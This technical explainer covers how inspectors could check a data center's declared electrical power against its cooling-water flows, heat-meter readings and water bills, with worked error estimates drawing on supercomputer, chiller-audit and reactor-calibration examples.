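# Cooling water and heat rejection as a check on a computing facility's declared power

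## Why must a computing site's electricity leave as heat?

A data center is a building or campus full of computers. Operators describe its size in megawatts (MW), the rate at which it draws electricity. A site's declared power is the figure that its operator or a state gives for it, and an undeclared load is any power drawn there that the figure leaves out. There is usually little reason to look for undeclared loads, but that could change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, sets out a treaty under which states would search for hidden AI computing, using clues such as electricity data and the heat of large sites.

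An inspector can check a computing site's declared power by reading the electricity meter or by estimating the power from the heat the site gives off. Nearly all the electricity that enters the site becomes heat, which the site must remove continuously to keep the machines from overheating. The warm water in the pipes, the water that evaporates and the cooling machinery on the roof are therefore all related to the power drawn. The residual is the power inferred from heat minus the declared power. A residual well above zero means either that the estimate is bad or that the site has a load nobody declared.

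### Where the energy goes inside a server

A server makes no product that carries energy away, unlike an aluminium smelter, where a good part of the electricity leaves the site as chemical energy in the metal. When a transistor switches, charge flows on or off a tiny capacitor through wires whose resistance turns the energy into heat. Idle transistors leak current, which also produces heat. Fans move air until friction stops it, which warms the air slightly.

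The results of a computation hold some energy, because a memory chip stores each bit as a small charge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts this energy at about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit. An exabyte of such memory (8 × 10¹⁸ bits), far more than a 100 MW site is likely to have, would hold about 80,000 joules. The site draws that much in under a thousandth of a second. The stored energy also does not build up, because the old charge drains away as heat when the machine overwrites a bit.

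Physics also sets a floor under the heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's logic gates spend at least 30,000 times as much on each switch. One might think that better chips would therefore weaken a check based on heat. They wouldn't. A better chip does more arithmetic per joule, but every joule it draws still ends up as heat. (The flip side is that heat measures power and not computation.)

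Industry sources give slightly different figures for the share of electricity that becomes heat. DatacenterDynamics' *Combining heat and compute* quotes Astrid Wynne of the company TechBuyer, who put the share that goes into generating data below 0.1 percent. Bellman (2019), in *Energy Efficiency*, a mailing-list post from a Swedish supercomputer centre, put the heat at 99 percent or more, with the rest leaving as noise and as light and current in network cables. Microsoft's *Modern datacenter heat energy reuse* (2026) treats 1 MWh of electricity as 1 MWh of heat. None of these sources gives a measurement, but the energy that leaves in other forms is easy to bound. An ordinary optical link launches about a milliwatt of light, so ten thousand fibres leaving a 100 MW site would carry about ten watts.

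### The energy balance of a 100 MW site

Now draw an imaginary line around the servers and their cooling machinery. Energy is conserved, so over any period:

electricity in = heat out + energy exported + increase in stored energy

"Heat out" excludes heat from the sun. Exported energy is mostly electricity the site sends back to the grid. Heat sold to a neighbour counts as heat out if someone measures it. When nothing is charging, warming up or flowing back to the grid, the equation simplifies to electricity in = heat out.

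A facility that draws a steady 100 MW uses as much power as roughly 100,000 American homes, going by the ratio in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers. That is about two thirds of the 147 MW that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for one building of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The 100 MW is facility power, which covers everything on site, including cooling, power conversion losses and lighting. IT power is the part that servers, storage and network equipment use. The usual measure relating the two is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy over a period, normally a year.

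*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 for American facilities that serve AI equipment. At that ratio, the example site uses about 87 MW of its 100 MW for IT and 13 MW for everything else. At 1.45, the 2024 average for all American data centers, only 69 MW would go to IT. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak capacity of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. It expects peak values to be slightly higher than annual ones because hot days require more cooling.

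All 100 MW the facility draws becomes heat, not just the 87 MW used by its IT equipment. A site may declare either figure, so anyone who infers facility power from the heat and compares it with declared IT power will find a 13 MW gap even if the declaration is accurate.

Storage complicates the energy balance because it lets heat leave the site at a different time from when the electricity that produced it arrives. The site's backup batteries might carry it for ten minutes, which takes 17 MWh. A chilled-water tank of 10,000 cubic metres, or four Olympic pools, absorbs about 116 MWh as it warms by 10 °C. Warming 50,000 tonnes of concrete and equipment by the same amount takes around 125 MWh. These figures are round, illustrative and probably generous. A much larger example is the iron-air battery that Google and the utility Xcel Energy plan in Minnesota to support a data center. Utility Dive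 gives its size as 300 MW and 30 GWh, and reports that Xcel calls it the largest yet announced by energy capacity.

| Store | Capacity | How long it could supply or absorb 100 MW | Largest effect on a 90-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup batteries | 17 MWh | 10 minutes | 0.008 MW |
| Chilled-water tank | 116 MWh | 1.2 hours | 0.05 MW |
| Building and equipment | 125 MWh | 1.3 hours | 0.06 MW |
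| Planned Minnesota battery | 30,000 MWh | 12.5 days | 14 MW |

An energy store can distort the balance by at most the amount it holds. To do so again, it must first return to its starting state, which undoes the distortion. Masking a steady 10 MW for 90 days would require storing 21,600 MWh, or about 186 of those water tanks. The Minnesota battery is big enough on paper, but Google describes it as storage on Xcel's grid, so it would fall outside a boundary drawn around the data center. Over a full year, even a battery of that size could shift the average by only 3.4 MW. An inspector can address most of the problem by averaging over months and recording the state of any large store at the start and end.

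Sunlight also adds little heat. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hall with 3,845 watts of IT power per square metre of floor. At that density, 87 MW needs about 23,000 square metres, and if the hall has a single storey, about 23 MW of sunlight lands on the roof at noon. Most of that heat stays outside. If 5 percent gets in (a guess for a pale, well-insulated roof), the cooling system must remove about 1 MW more at midday, and perhaps a fifth of that averaged over day and night. In cold weather, heat escapes through the walls and the correction changes sign.

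Waste heat from on-site generators can inflate the estimate of a site's power. A gas turbine that turns 40 percent of its fuel energy into electricity burns 250 MW of gas to supply 100 MW, and the other 150 MW leaves as heat through the exhaust or the turbine's own cooling. If the boundary for the calculation includes the turbine, the site appears to draw two and a half times its real power. The boundary therefore has to run between the generator and the servers, so that the generator's electricity counts as an input and its waste heat is excluded. This problem arises at some of the largest sites, including Abilene, where Epoch AI has identified gas turbines.

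### From the chip to the open air

In an older data center, air carries the heat away from the servers. AI servers increasingly use cold plates, metal blocks on the chips with liquid running through them. The liquid circulates in a coolant loop, a closed circuit that picks up heat at the rack and gives it up at a heat exchanger to a second loop, which serves the whole building. Ko and colleagues write the same balance for each loop:

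heat carried = mass of coolant per second × specific heat of the coolant × temperature rise

Their hall has 2.1 MW of IT power. At full load, its building loop moves 97 litres a second and warms by 5 °C. With the same temperature rise, the example site would have to pump about 4 cubic metres of water a second. Some heat escapes to the room air instead of entering the liquid, and an inspector who measured only the liquid would miss it. Ko and colleagues let 5 percent of the processor heat escape this way in one set of runs and 20 percent in another.

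If the building loop has to be colder than the weather allows, it passes through a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves heat from cold water to warmer water or air. The chiller's compressor uses electricity, which also becomes heat. The chiller in Ko and colleagues' model is rated to move 5.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, so it has to reject 6.5 units for every 5.5 it takes from the servers. If the example site ran chillers like that all year, they would draw about 16 MW, more than its entire 13 MW of overhead. A PUE of 1.145 therefore implies that the site switches its chillers off for much of the year and uses outdoor air for cooling instead, which engineers call free cooling.

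The site must finally release its heat outdoors. In the cooling tower that *DCcluster-Opt* (2025) models for a simulator of data center workloads, fans draw air through a packing material while warm water sprays over it, and the water that evaporates carries away most of the heat. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled evaporative systems in 57 cities and got annual WUE values from 0.38 to 2.63. For the example site, that means 0.8 to 5.5 million litres a day.

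Dry cooling uses a closed coil and fans, and evaporates no water. It can also use much less electricity. In Ko and colleagues' simulation of the same six summer days in Tampa, the chiller and cooling tower drew 260 to 386 kW, while the fans of a dry cooler drew 9 to 17 kW for the same computing load, because the dry-cooled hall ran on much warmer water. *Compute at Scale* (2023) mentions that some sites pass their heat to a nearby body of water. Others sell it. In the arrangement Microsoft describes, hot air from the servers warms water in a heat exchanger, and pipes carry the water to a district heating network, where a heat pump raises the temperature to what homes need.

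### Four kinds of evidence, and who has to agree

Measuring the coolant is the most direct method. The formula above gives the heat from the coolant's flow rate and its temperatures before and after the load. The accuracy depends on the instruments and on which pipes they cover. These measurements are made inside the plant, so the operator has to let the inspector in or hand over the readings.

Water records exist off-site, at the water utility or the permitting authority, and a checker can get them only if those bodies cooperate or publish them. The records are no use for checking a site that evaporates no water.

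Epoch AI works out a site's cooling capacity, without needing the site's consent, by counting cooling units and fans in satellite images and looking for permits. Cooling capacity is the most heat the equipment can reject in given weather. It doesn't depend on how much of the equipment is in use, so a half-empty building and a full one can look the same.

Thermal images record warm surfaces, which gives some sign of whether the equipment is running. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort detection methods by the permission each requires: satellites need none, aircraft and drones need access to the airspace, and electricity records need the utility's permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would use infrared images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. That seems sensible, because the evidence that needs no consent is also collected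 furthest from the pipes that carry the heat away. It also matters who owns the instruments and keeps the records, since a heat reading from the operator's own control system is hardly independent evidence.

### What an electricity meter can miss

A meter registers only the current that passes through it. Malaysia's Energy Commission (2022) described raids on five vacant premises around Kajang where illegal connections bypassed the meter, costing the utility more than RM1.3 million. *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* (Weeks, Chan and Ismail, Bloomberg, December 2025) reports that the authorities recorded about 14,000 illicit bitcoin-mining sites over five years. Drones now sweep rows of shops and abandoned houses for unexpected heat, and some miners have put up heat shields in response. Police also carry handheld sensors to detect irregular power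 use, and neighbours' complaints prompt some searches. In these cases heat was only a lead for finding sites, and nobody was trying to work out a site's megawatts from its temperature.

At a large data center, the unmetered supply could be a second power line or an on-site generator, neither of which would appear in a utility's records. A faulty meter would have the same effect without any dishonesty. If the example site's meter reads 100 MW while an undeclared turbine supplies another 20 MW, the cooling system has to reject 120 MW of heat, regardless of the electricity's source.

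## How accurately can coolant measurements recover the power drawn?

An inspector can notice an extra 20 MW from an undeclared turbine only if the error in the heat measurement is well below 20 percent. Good instruments on a water pipe can measure the heat it carries to within about 1 percent. Larger errors come from heat that never enters the pipe, and from a faulty sensor or wrong constant that shifts every reading the same way.

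### From flow and temperature to megawatts

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. For water it is about 4,180 joules, so a kilogram that enters a hall at 20 °C and leaves at 30 °C has picked up about 41,800 joules. Multiplying that figure by the number of kilograms that pass each second gives the heat flow in joules per second, or watts.

Suppose all of the example site's 100 MW ends up in one water loop that warms by 10 °C. Each kilogram of water absorbs about 41,800 joules, so the loop must carry about 2,390 kilograms, or 2.4 cubic metres, a second. Power estimated from the flow and temperature rise comes out low while the water or the building is still warming up.

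Because flow, specific heat and temperature difference multiply, small percentage errors in them add. At worst, a 1 percent error in flow and a 1 percent error in the temperature difference make a 2 percent error in heat. Unrelated errors partly cancel, and engineers usually combine them like this, with each error in percent:

(error in heat)² ≈ (error in flow)² + (error in specific heat)² + (error in temperature difference)²

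The same thermometer error causes a larger percentage error in the calculated power when the water warms less. An error of 0.1 °C is 1 percent of a 10 °C difference but 2 percent of a 5 °C difference. The table adds a flow error of 1 percent and assumes the specific heat is correct.

| Temperature difference | Water needed for 100 MW | Error from 0.1 °C | Combined error in heat |
|---|---|---|---|
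| 10 °C | 2.4 m³/s | 1% | 1.4%, or 1.4 MW |
| 5 °C | 4.8 m³/s | 2% | 2.2%, or 2.2 MW |
| 2 °C | 12 m³/s | 5% | 5.1%, or 5.1 MW |

Pumping more water than the machines need therefore makes their heat harder to measure. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) studied a year of records from the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Its pumps move about 200 kilograms of water a second in winter and 350 to 400 in summer. At a typical load of 9 MW of heat, the water would warm by roughly 11 °C in winter and 6 °C in summer, so the same thermometers would give nearly twice the percentage error in summer. The median flow was 50 percent more than cooling required. Jadhav and Liu's proposed controls would save energy by cutting the average flow from 257 to 189 kilograms a second, which would also widen the temperature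 difference by about a third.

Instrument accuracy varies widely. A sample instrument list in Singapore's audit code for building cooling includes thermometers accurate to 0.03 °C and flow meters accurate to 0.5 percent. Two such thermometers measure the temperature difference to about 0.04 °C. Combined with the flow meter, they measure the heat to about 0.7 percent at a 10 °C difference or 1 percent at 5 °C. *iDataCool* (2013) describes a water-cooled computing cluster whose rack circuit had a flow meter with a specified accuracy of 1 percent, while simpler meters on the other circuits were accurate only to about 10 percent. On the example site, a 10 percent meter would leave an uncertainty of 10 MW however good the thermometers were.

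Metering one branch and scaling up is also risky. Frontier's water divides into three active branches. One carries half of the water but about 63 percent of the heat, because its water warms by almost 14 °C, compared with 8 °C in the other two. An inspector who measured one of the cooler branches and scaled up by flow would miss about a quarter of the heat, while scaling up from the hot branch would overstate the total by about a quarter.

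### Which liquid is in the pipe?

The specific heat in the formula depends on the coolant, and many loops contain glycol, an antifreeze that lowers it. Jadhav and Liu found that software computes the heat figures in Frontier's records from flow and temperature, so these figures are not independent measurements. The software uses a specific heat of 3,709 joules per kilogram per degree in all 49,869 records. For their model, Jadhav and Liu used 3,500, a standard value for an even mix of glycol and water. The 6 percent gap made the model overpredict the returning coolant's temperature by 0.5 to 0.9 °C throughout the year.

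The gap may be smaller than it looks. The records convert volume to mass as if a litre of coolant weighed one kilogram, but a litre of that mix weighs about 1.06 kilograms. Multiplying 3,500 by 1.06 gives 3,710, so the constant in the records could be correct for glycol and already adjusted for density.

A bigger puzzle is that Jadhav and Liu describe the metered loop as containing pure water, with glycol only in the loop nearest the servers. If that is right, the constant should be about 4,180, and every heat figure for the year is about 11 percent too low. The same mistake at the example site would hide 11 MW. To rule it out, an inspector would want the raw flows and temperatures, and preferably a sample of the liquid.

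### The chiller balance and Singapore's test

A site that uses chillers can test its heat instruments against each other, because the heat on a chiller's warm and cold sides should differ only by the compressor's power:

heat rejected = heat absorbed + compressor power

The chiller's cold and warm sides each have their own flow meter and thermometers, and an electricity meter covers the compressor. The heat measured on the warm side should equal the heat measured on the cold side plus the compressor's electricity. If it doesn't, at least one instrument is wrong. The cold-side measurement is the better match for declared IT power, although it also includes heat from lights and pumps. The warm-side measurement is closer to facility power because it includes the compressor, but neither measurement includes heat from outdoor transformers and cooling-tower fans.

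Singapore has made this balance a legal test. The Building and Construction Authority's *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023) applies it to water-cooled plants that provide comfort cooling. (Data centres are among the exceptions for buildings with refitted cooling systems, so the test is mainly useful here as a model.) When the authority serves a notice, the building's owner must appoint a mechanical engineer or registered auditor, who records the plant every minute for at least a week. For each minute of normal operating hours, the auditor calculates:

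percent heat balance = (heat absorbed + compressor power − heat rejected) ÷ heat rejected × 100

At least 80 percent of the results must fall within 5 percent of zero.

The auditor must first check the permanent thermometers against a calibrated one accurate to 0.05 °C. If the average gap over at least 20 pairs of readings exceeds 0.07 °C, the owner must recalibrate or replace the sensor. The auditor also confirms that the flow meters have no correction factor or offset programmed in, that the branch flows add up to the flow in the main pipe, and that each power meter agrees with the machine's own display to within 3 percent. Finally, the owner submits a calculation showing that the plant's measured efficiency is within 5 percent of the true value. These checks are sensible but still allow some error. Two thermometers that were each off by 0.07 °C in opposite directions would pass, and would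 change the measured heat by 1.4 percent at a 10 °C temperature difference or 2.8 percent at 5 °C.

Some electrical inputs must be corrected before they go into the balance. If a compressor's motor sits outside the refrigerant circuit, the heat from its losses goes into the plant room, so a 90 percent efficient motor that draws 100 kW counts as 90 kW. Friction inside pumps, by contrast, warms the water. In the code's example, a pump that draws 30 kW adds 5.4 kW of heat to the chilled water.

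The code also includes a worked example with 22 one-minute readings. The imbalance ranges from −6.8 to +4.6 percent, and 18 of the readings (82 percent) fall within the limit, just enough to pass. Totaling each side over all 22 minutes before comparing them reduces the imbalance to −1.6 percent.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

That improvement comes from averaging out random error, which pushes some readings up and others down. If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred readings makes the random error ten times smaller. A week of one-minute readings contains about 10,000, so averaging them would reduce a 5 percent random error to about 0.05 percent. In practice, the improvement is smaller because neighbouring readings tend to share the same disturbance.

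Bias is an error that pushes every reading the same way, so averaging does not reduce it. If the true temperature difference is 10 °C, measuring it 0.1 °C too low makes the calculated heat 1 percent too low, even when averaged over 90 days. An offset common to both thermometers cancels because the formula uses only the difference between their readings, so engineers like to use matched pairs. Putting both sensors in the same water shows whether they agree.

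The chiller balance is poor at detecting an error shared by the flow meters on both sides. A chiller might absorb 85 MW of heat, use 15 MW in its compressor and reject 100 MW. If both flow meters read 3 percent low, the auditor gets 82.45 + 15 = 97.45 MW on one side and 97 MW on the other, an imbalance of less than half a percent. The plant passes the check even though its heat figures are 3 percent too low. This could happen if the same contractor made the same mistake when setting up both meters.

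Ready-made heat meters combine a flow sensor, a pair of thermometers and a calculator. *Waste heat in data center*, a page by the instrument maker KROHNE, lists only process control as the requirement for the temperature sensors on a data center's supply and return lines. For measuring thermal energy, it calls for compliance with MI004, the part of the European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive that covers heat meters.

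The directive's 2014 text sorts heat meters into three accuracy classes and adds up the errors allowed for the flow sensor, the thermometers and the calculator. For a class 2 meter designed for temperature differences down to 3 °C, the total allowed error is about 4.2 percent at a difference of 10 °C and 5.4 percent at 5 °C. For a class 1 meter, it is about one percentage point lower. A good meter should normally do better than these legal limits, but approval alone does not establish 1 percent accuracy.

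### Reactors, where the heat balance sets the power limit

Nuclear power plants rely heavily on this kind of measurement because their licences cap the heat a reactor may produce. Operators calculate the power from the flow of feedwater and the energy each kilogram gains as it turns into steam. That gain is roughly 1,800 kilojoules, compared with 42 for a kilogram of cooling water that warms by 10 °C. A small thermometer error therefore hardly matters in a reactor, and nearly all the difficulty is in measuring the flow.

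The conventional flow meter is a venturi, a narrowed piece of pipe in which faster flow causes a larger drop in pressure. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Nuclear Feedwater Flow Measurement Application Guide* (1999) explains that deposits foul the narrow part, which raises the pressure drop and makes the flow look higher than it is. Operators who hold the indicated power at 100 percent then unknowingly run the reactor below its limit. An article in NEI Magazine puts the loss at 0.5 to 3 percent, and says American safety analyses had to allow 2 percent for uncertainty in power. Other faults, such as a cracked sensing tube, can make the flow look too low, so the reactor runs above its limit. At a computing site, such errors could lead to a false accusation if the meter reads high, or conceal a load if it reads low.

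Ultrasonic meters measure flow by sending sound through the water, which avoids the problem of fouled venturis. EPRI reports that vendors of meters other than venturis claimed uncertainties of 0.2 to 1 percent per pipe. It could not fully assess these claims because the vendors calculated uncertainty in very different ways and kept the underlying data private. The NEI Magazine article, which reads like the maker's case for an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow, gives the meter's error as 0.5 percent or better. It also says that averaging over ten minutes to two hours reduces the statistical uncertainty to 0.1 percent. If so, most of the remaining error is bias, for which EPRI's guide suggests many possible causes, such as a wrong figure for the pipe's area or flow disturbed by nearby pipework.

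These figures are encouraging for computing sites, but they come from plants where a 1 percent error costs a lot of money. Small research reactors may be a fairer comparison, and nuclear inspectors monitor the coolant at some of them. Hassan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Thermal Power in the 3 MW TRIGA MARK II*, tested a reactor in Bangladesh at indicated powers of 1, 1.5 and 2 MW. The coolant measurements gave 832, 1,294 and 1,755 kW, 12 to 17 percent below the indicated powers.

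Small temperature differences are part of the explanation. The water on the reactor's side of the heat exchanger cooled by only 1.8 to 2.6 °C, so an error of 0.1 °C in that difference changes the calculated heat by 4 to 6 percent. The paper gives temperatures only to the nearest tenth of a degree. At 1 MW, the calculated heat received by the cold side was also 13 percent below the heat given up by the hot side, but at 2 MW it was 6 percent above it. The paper gives a second total for the 2 MW run, 1,584 kW, which would make the shortfall 21 percent.

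The runs may also have been too short. Each lasted 20 minutes, and by the paper's calibration figure, the reactor's pool absorbs about 27 kWh for each degree it warms. If the pool warmed by 2 °C during the 1 MW run, that would account for the entire shortfall. The paper doesn't report the warming within each run, but the tank's temperature was about 3 °C higher at each successive power level. Hassan and colleagues list stored heat among the possible causes, along with unsteady flow and old analogue instruments. They also treat the indicated power as the true power, although a calibration is meant to check it.

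They got a better result by measuring how fast the reactor pool warmed. They shut off the cooling, stirred the water and ran the reactor at an indicated 100 kW for an hour. This gave 98 kW, an error of 2 percent. The error is probably closer to about 4 percent, since the two warming rates in the paper, 3.61 and 3.9 °C an hour, give 96 and 104 kW when put into its formula, but that is still much better than 17 percent.

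The most useful precedent for a computing site is a calibration in Ljubljana, Slovenia, cited by Hassan and colleagues. Researchers there warmed a reactor pool with electric heaters of known power to measure how much heat the water absorbed per degree. This reduced the uncertainty of the reactor's thermal power to about 2 percent. An inspector could similarly put a heater of known power into a coolant loop and check that the heat reading rises by the right amount. This one test would expose a wrong flow reading, a bad thermometer or the wrong constant for glycol.

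### The heat that liquid cooling leaves in the room

Cold plates carry much of a site's heat into pipes where instruments can measure it. According to *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025), the liquid can reach 50 °C and be cooled with water straight from a cooling tower, so the site may not need chillers for it. But the plates normally cover only the chips that give off the most heat, and air still cools the rest of the server.

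Ko and colleagues write the split as two equations, in which φ is the fraction of processor heat that escapes to the room:

heat to liquid = (1 − φ) × processor power

heat to room air = φ × processor power + losses in the backup power supply

An inspector who measures only the heat carried by the liquid has to divide it by 1 − φ to get the processor power. If the liquid carries 80 MW, the processors draw 84 MW when φ is 5 percent and 100 MW when it is 20 percent. Both values of φ appear in Ko and colleagues' simulations. The 16 MW difference is far larger than the error from any decent flow meter or thermometer. Even if φ were zero, the losses in the backup supply would still go into the air.

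Measurements at real machines put the escaping share within that range. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) describes a cluster whose buyers specified warm-water cooling to cut the heat reaching the room to almost nothing. The liquid carried away about 90 percent of the electrical power. This share stayed the same as the incoming water got warmer, which suggests that the racks were well insulated. At the cluster described in *iDataCool*, however, hotter water warmed less because the system leaked some heat to its surroundings. An inspector can correct for a steady share fairly easily, but if the share drifts with temperature, the inspector has to measure it across the seasons.

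Even a perfectly steady share describes only the liquid-cooled servers. If an operator adds 10 MW of ordinary air-cooled machines to the same hall, the liquid reading hardly changes, so the inspector has to measure the room's heat separately. This is fairly simple if the air conditioning passes the heat to chilled water, which can have its own flow meter and thermometers. It is much harder if fans blow the warm air straight outside. Carrying 10 MW at a 10 °C difference takes about 830 cubic metres of air a second, spread across large openings where speed and temperature vary from place to place.

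### Frontier's missing heat

In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) separately analyze the 2023 data from Frontier, a much larger machine. They report an average computing load of about 12 MW and average waste heat of around 9 MW, but don't explain the difference, which is about a quarter of the computing load.

Heat lost to the air probably doesn't explain the gap, because Jadhav and Liu describe Frontier as entirely liquid-cooled. A wrong specific heat could explain some of it. If the metered loop contains pure water, correcting the specific heat raises the 9 MW figure to about 10 MW and leaves 2 MW unexplained.

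The gap also depends on where the electricity is metered. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024) trace the power through rectifiers, which convert alternating current to direct current at 96 percent efficiency. A meter placed after the rectifiers would miss the lost 4 percent, so the true input would be 12.5 MW and the gap would be larger.

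Some equipment may count towards the computing load but release its heat into a different cooling circuit. The typical ranges in the same analysis are loosely consistent with this. Computing power runs from 8 to 29 MW and waste heat from 5 to 25 MW, so the gap is 3 MW at the low end and 4 MW at the high end, which looks more like a fixed load than a percentage error. This evidence is weak, however, because Jadhav and Liu's other paper gives the heat as 8 to 28 MW.

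Whatever its cause, a gap like this could hide undeclared power from an inspector. If the example site's coolant also carried only three quarters of its power, the inspector would infer 75 MW from an honest 100 MW. With the undeclared 20 MW turbine running, the estimate would rise to 90 MW, still below the declared figure. Scaling the heat up to match the electricity meter would correct the estimate only if the meter captured all the site's power during calibration. If the turbine was already running then, the correction would treat its heat as part of the metered load, and every later comparison would appear consistent. The inspector would instead have to account for the missing heat by examining the pipework and running independent tests, such as known workloads on separately metered racks.

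## What can water records say about power?

An inspector who can't get into the plant room may still be able to get the site's water bill. If the site uses cooling towers, most of its heat leaves in evaporated water, so its water use rises and falls with its power. The connection is looser than the one between coolant and heat, because some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water, and some of the water leaves as liquid. The bill alone may give the power only to within a factor of two. A second meter on the tower's drain and some weather data can reduce the error to several percent.

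### From heat to evaporated water

Evaporating a kilogram of water at 30 °C takes about 2.43 megajoules (MJ) of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes 3.6 ÷ 2.43, or about 1.5 kilograms (1.5 litres) of water. This figure changes by only about 1 percent for every 10 °C change in the water's temperature.

Some of the heat leaves as warm air instead. How much depends largely on the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and air blowing past. This is also the lowest temperature to which a tower can cool its water. When the wet-bulb temperature is low, the air leaving the tower is usually cold too, and cold air can't hold much vapour. Warming a kilogram of saturated air from 5 to 6 °C lets it carry about 0.4 grams more vapour, compared with about 1.3 grams more from 25 to 26 °C. Warming the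 air itself takes about a kilojoule in either case. On a cold day, a tower therefore gives up a larger share of its heat as warm air and evaporates less water.

On a hot, dry day, air can enter the cooling tower warmer than it leaves. Evaporation then has to remove heat from the incoming air as well as from the site, so the tower evaporates more than 1.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat from the site.

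The table shows three cases, each calculated from the standard properties of moist air and an assumed temperature for the air leaving the tower.

| Air entering the tower | Wet-bulb temperature | Saturated air leaving | Water evaporated per kWh of heat | Evaporation at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C, 80% humidity | 4 °C | 20 °C | 0.9 litres | 2,200 m³ a day |
| 20 °C, 50% humidity | 14 °C | 27 °C | 1.2 litres | 2,900 m³ a day |
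| 35 °C, 20% humidity | 19 °C | 28 °C | 1.7 litres | 4,000 m³ a day |

The load is the same in every row, but evaporation nearly doubles from the first row to the last. An inspector who compared a January water bill with a July one and ignored the weather could easily mistake the extra evaporation for added load.

A reasonable estimate is that evaporation removes 85 percent of the heat over a whole year, which takes about 1.26 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat. The example site produces 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. If all of it reaches the towers, the site evaporates about 3,000 cubic metres of water a day, a little more than an Olympic pool holds. Like the heat measured on a chiller's warm side, evaporation follows facility power more closely than IT power.

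### Why a tower takes in more water than it evaporates

Evaporation leaves dissolved minerals behind. If the operator only replaced the water that evaporated, the minerals would build up until they coated the pipes, so the operator drains some of the concentrated water, called blowdown. The moving air also carries a few droplets out of the tower, called drift. Makeup water replaces all three losses:

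makeup = evaporation + blowdown + drift

Cycles of concentration (C) are how many times more mineral-rich the tower's water is than its makeup water. Vapour carries no minerals, so every mineral that arrives with the makeup has to leave with the blowdown or the drift. Each litre of those carries C times as much mineral as a litre of makeup. When the concentration is steady, this means:

makeup = C × (blowdown + drift)

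Combining the two equations gives makeup in terms of evaporation:

makeup = evaporation × C ÷ (C − 1)

For the example site, with 3,000 cubic metres evaporating each day, the results are:

| Cycles of concentration | Makeup per day | Blowdown and drift per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 m³ | 3,000 m³ |
| 4 | 4,000 m³ | 1,000 m³ |
| 6 | 3,600 m³ | 600 m³ |
| 10 | 3,300 m³ | 300 m³ |

Drift, the water that escapes as droplets, is a tiny part of the water a cooling tower uses. If a tower loses 0.005 percent of its circulating water this way, a site that circulates 2.4 cubic metres a second loses about 10 cubic metres a day.

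Uncertainty about C matters most when C is low. Going from 2 to 4 cycles saves 2,000 cubic metres a day, while going from 6 to 10 saves only about 300. An operator who improved the water treatment and moved from 2 cycles to 4 could increase power from 100 MW to 150 MW without changing the water bill. C is easy to measure. Dissolved minerals make water conduct electricity, so an inspector can estimate C by dividing the conductivity of the tower's water by that of the makeup. But this requires a sample from the tower in addition to the bill.

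### From a water bill back to megawatts

To work backwards, the inspector first estimates the evaporation and then uses:

power in MW = evaporation in m³ per day ÷ (24 × litres evaporated per kWh)

Suppose the facility is billed for an average of 4,000 cubic metres of water a day. An inspector who knows nothing else about the towers might allow C to range from 2 to 6, and the share of heat leaving by evaporation from 75 to 95 percent. The evaporation is then between 2,000 and 3,300 cubic metres a day, and the power between 59 and 125 MW. That would rule out a declared power of 30 MW, but the range is far too wide to reveal an extra 20 MW.

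| What the inspector knows | Evaporation per day | Inferred power |
|---|---|---|
| The water bill only | 2,000 to 3,300 m³ | 59 to 125 MW |
| The bill and a blowdown meter reading of 1,000 m³ | 3,000 m³ | 89 to 113 MW |
| Both, with weather and tower records that narrow the evaporated share to 82–88% | 3,000 m³ | 96 to 103 MW |

If the blowdown is metered, the inspector can subtract it from the makeup to find the evaporation, without needing C. The subtraction magnifies the meters' relative errors. If each meter is accurate to 2 percent and their errors are unrelated, the evaporation is uncertain by 2.7 percent at 4 cycles and 4.5 percent at 2 cycles, where the blowdown is half the makeup.

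A blowdown meter also helps to tell a new load from a change in water treatment. If the undeclared 20 MW turbine from the earlier example starts up, makeup at 4 cycles rises from 4,000 to 4,800 cubic metres a day. A drop in C from 4 to about 2.7 would raise makeup by the same amount without any extra load, so the bill would be the same in both cases. The blowdown meter would show 1,200 cubic metres a day with the new load and 1,800 with the change in treatment.

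Monthly records are better than an annual total because they can reveal a new load. With a steady load, evaporation should follow a seasonal curve that the inspector can predict from local weather. A new load raises evaporation above that curve from the month it starts. The method assumes that all the metered water goes to the cooling towers. Water used for lawns and toilets or lost to leaks makes the power estimate too high, and tower water from a private well that isn't on the bill makes it too low.

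### Withdrawal, consumption and once-through cooling

Withdrawal is the water a site takes from its source, and consumption is the part that doesn't return, mainly because it evaporates. For the example site at 4 cycles, withdrawal is 4,000 cubic metres a day and consumption is 3,000, if the blowdown goes back to a river or a sewage works. Only consumption is directly related to heat, so an inspector who used withdrawal in its place would overestimate the heat by a third at 4 cycles and by a factor of two at 2 cycles.

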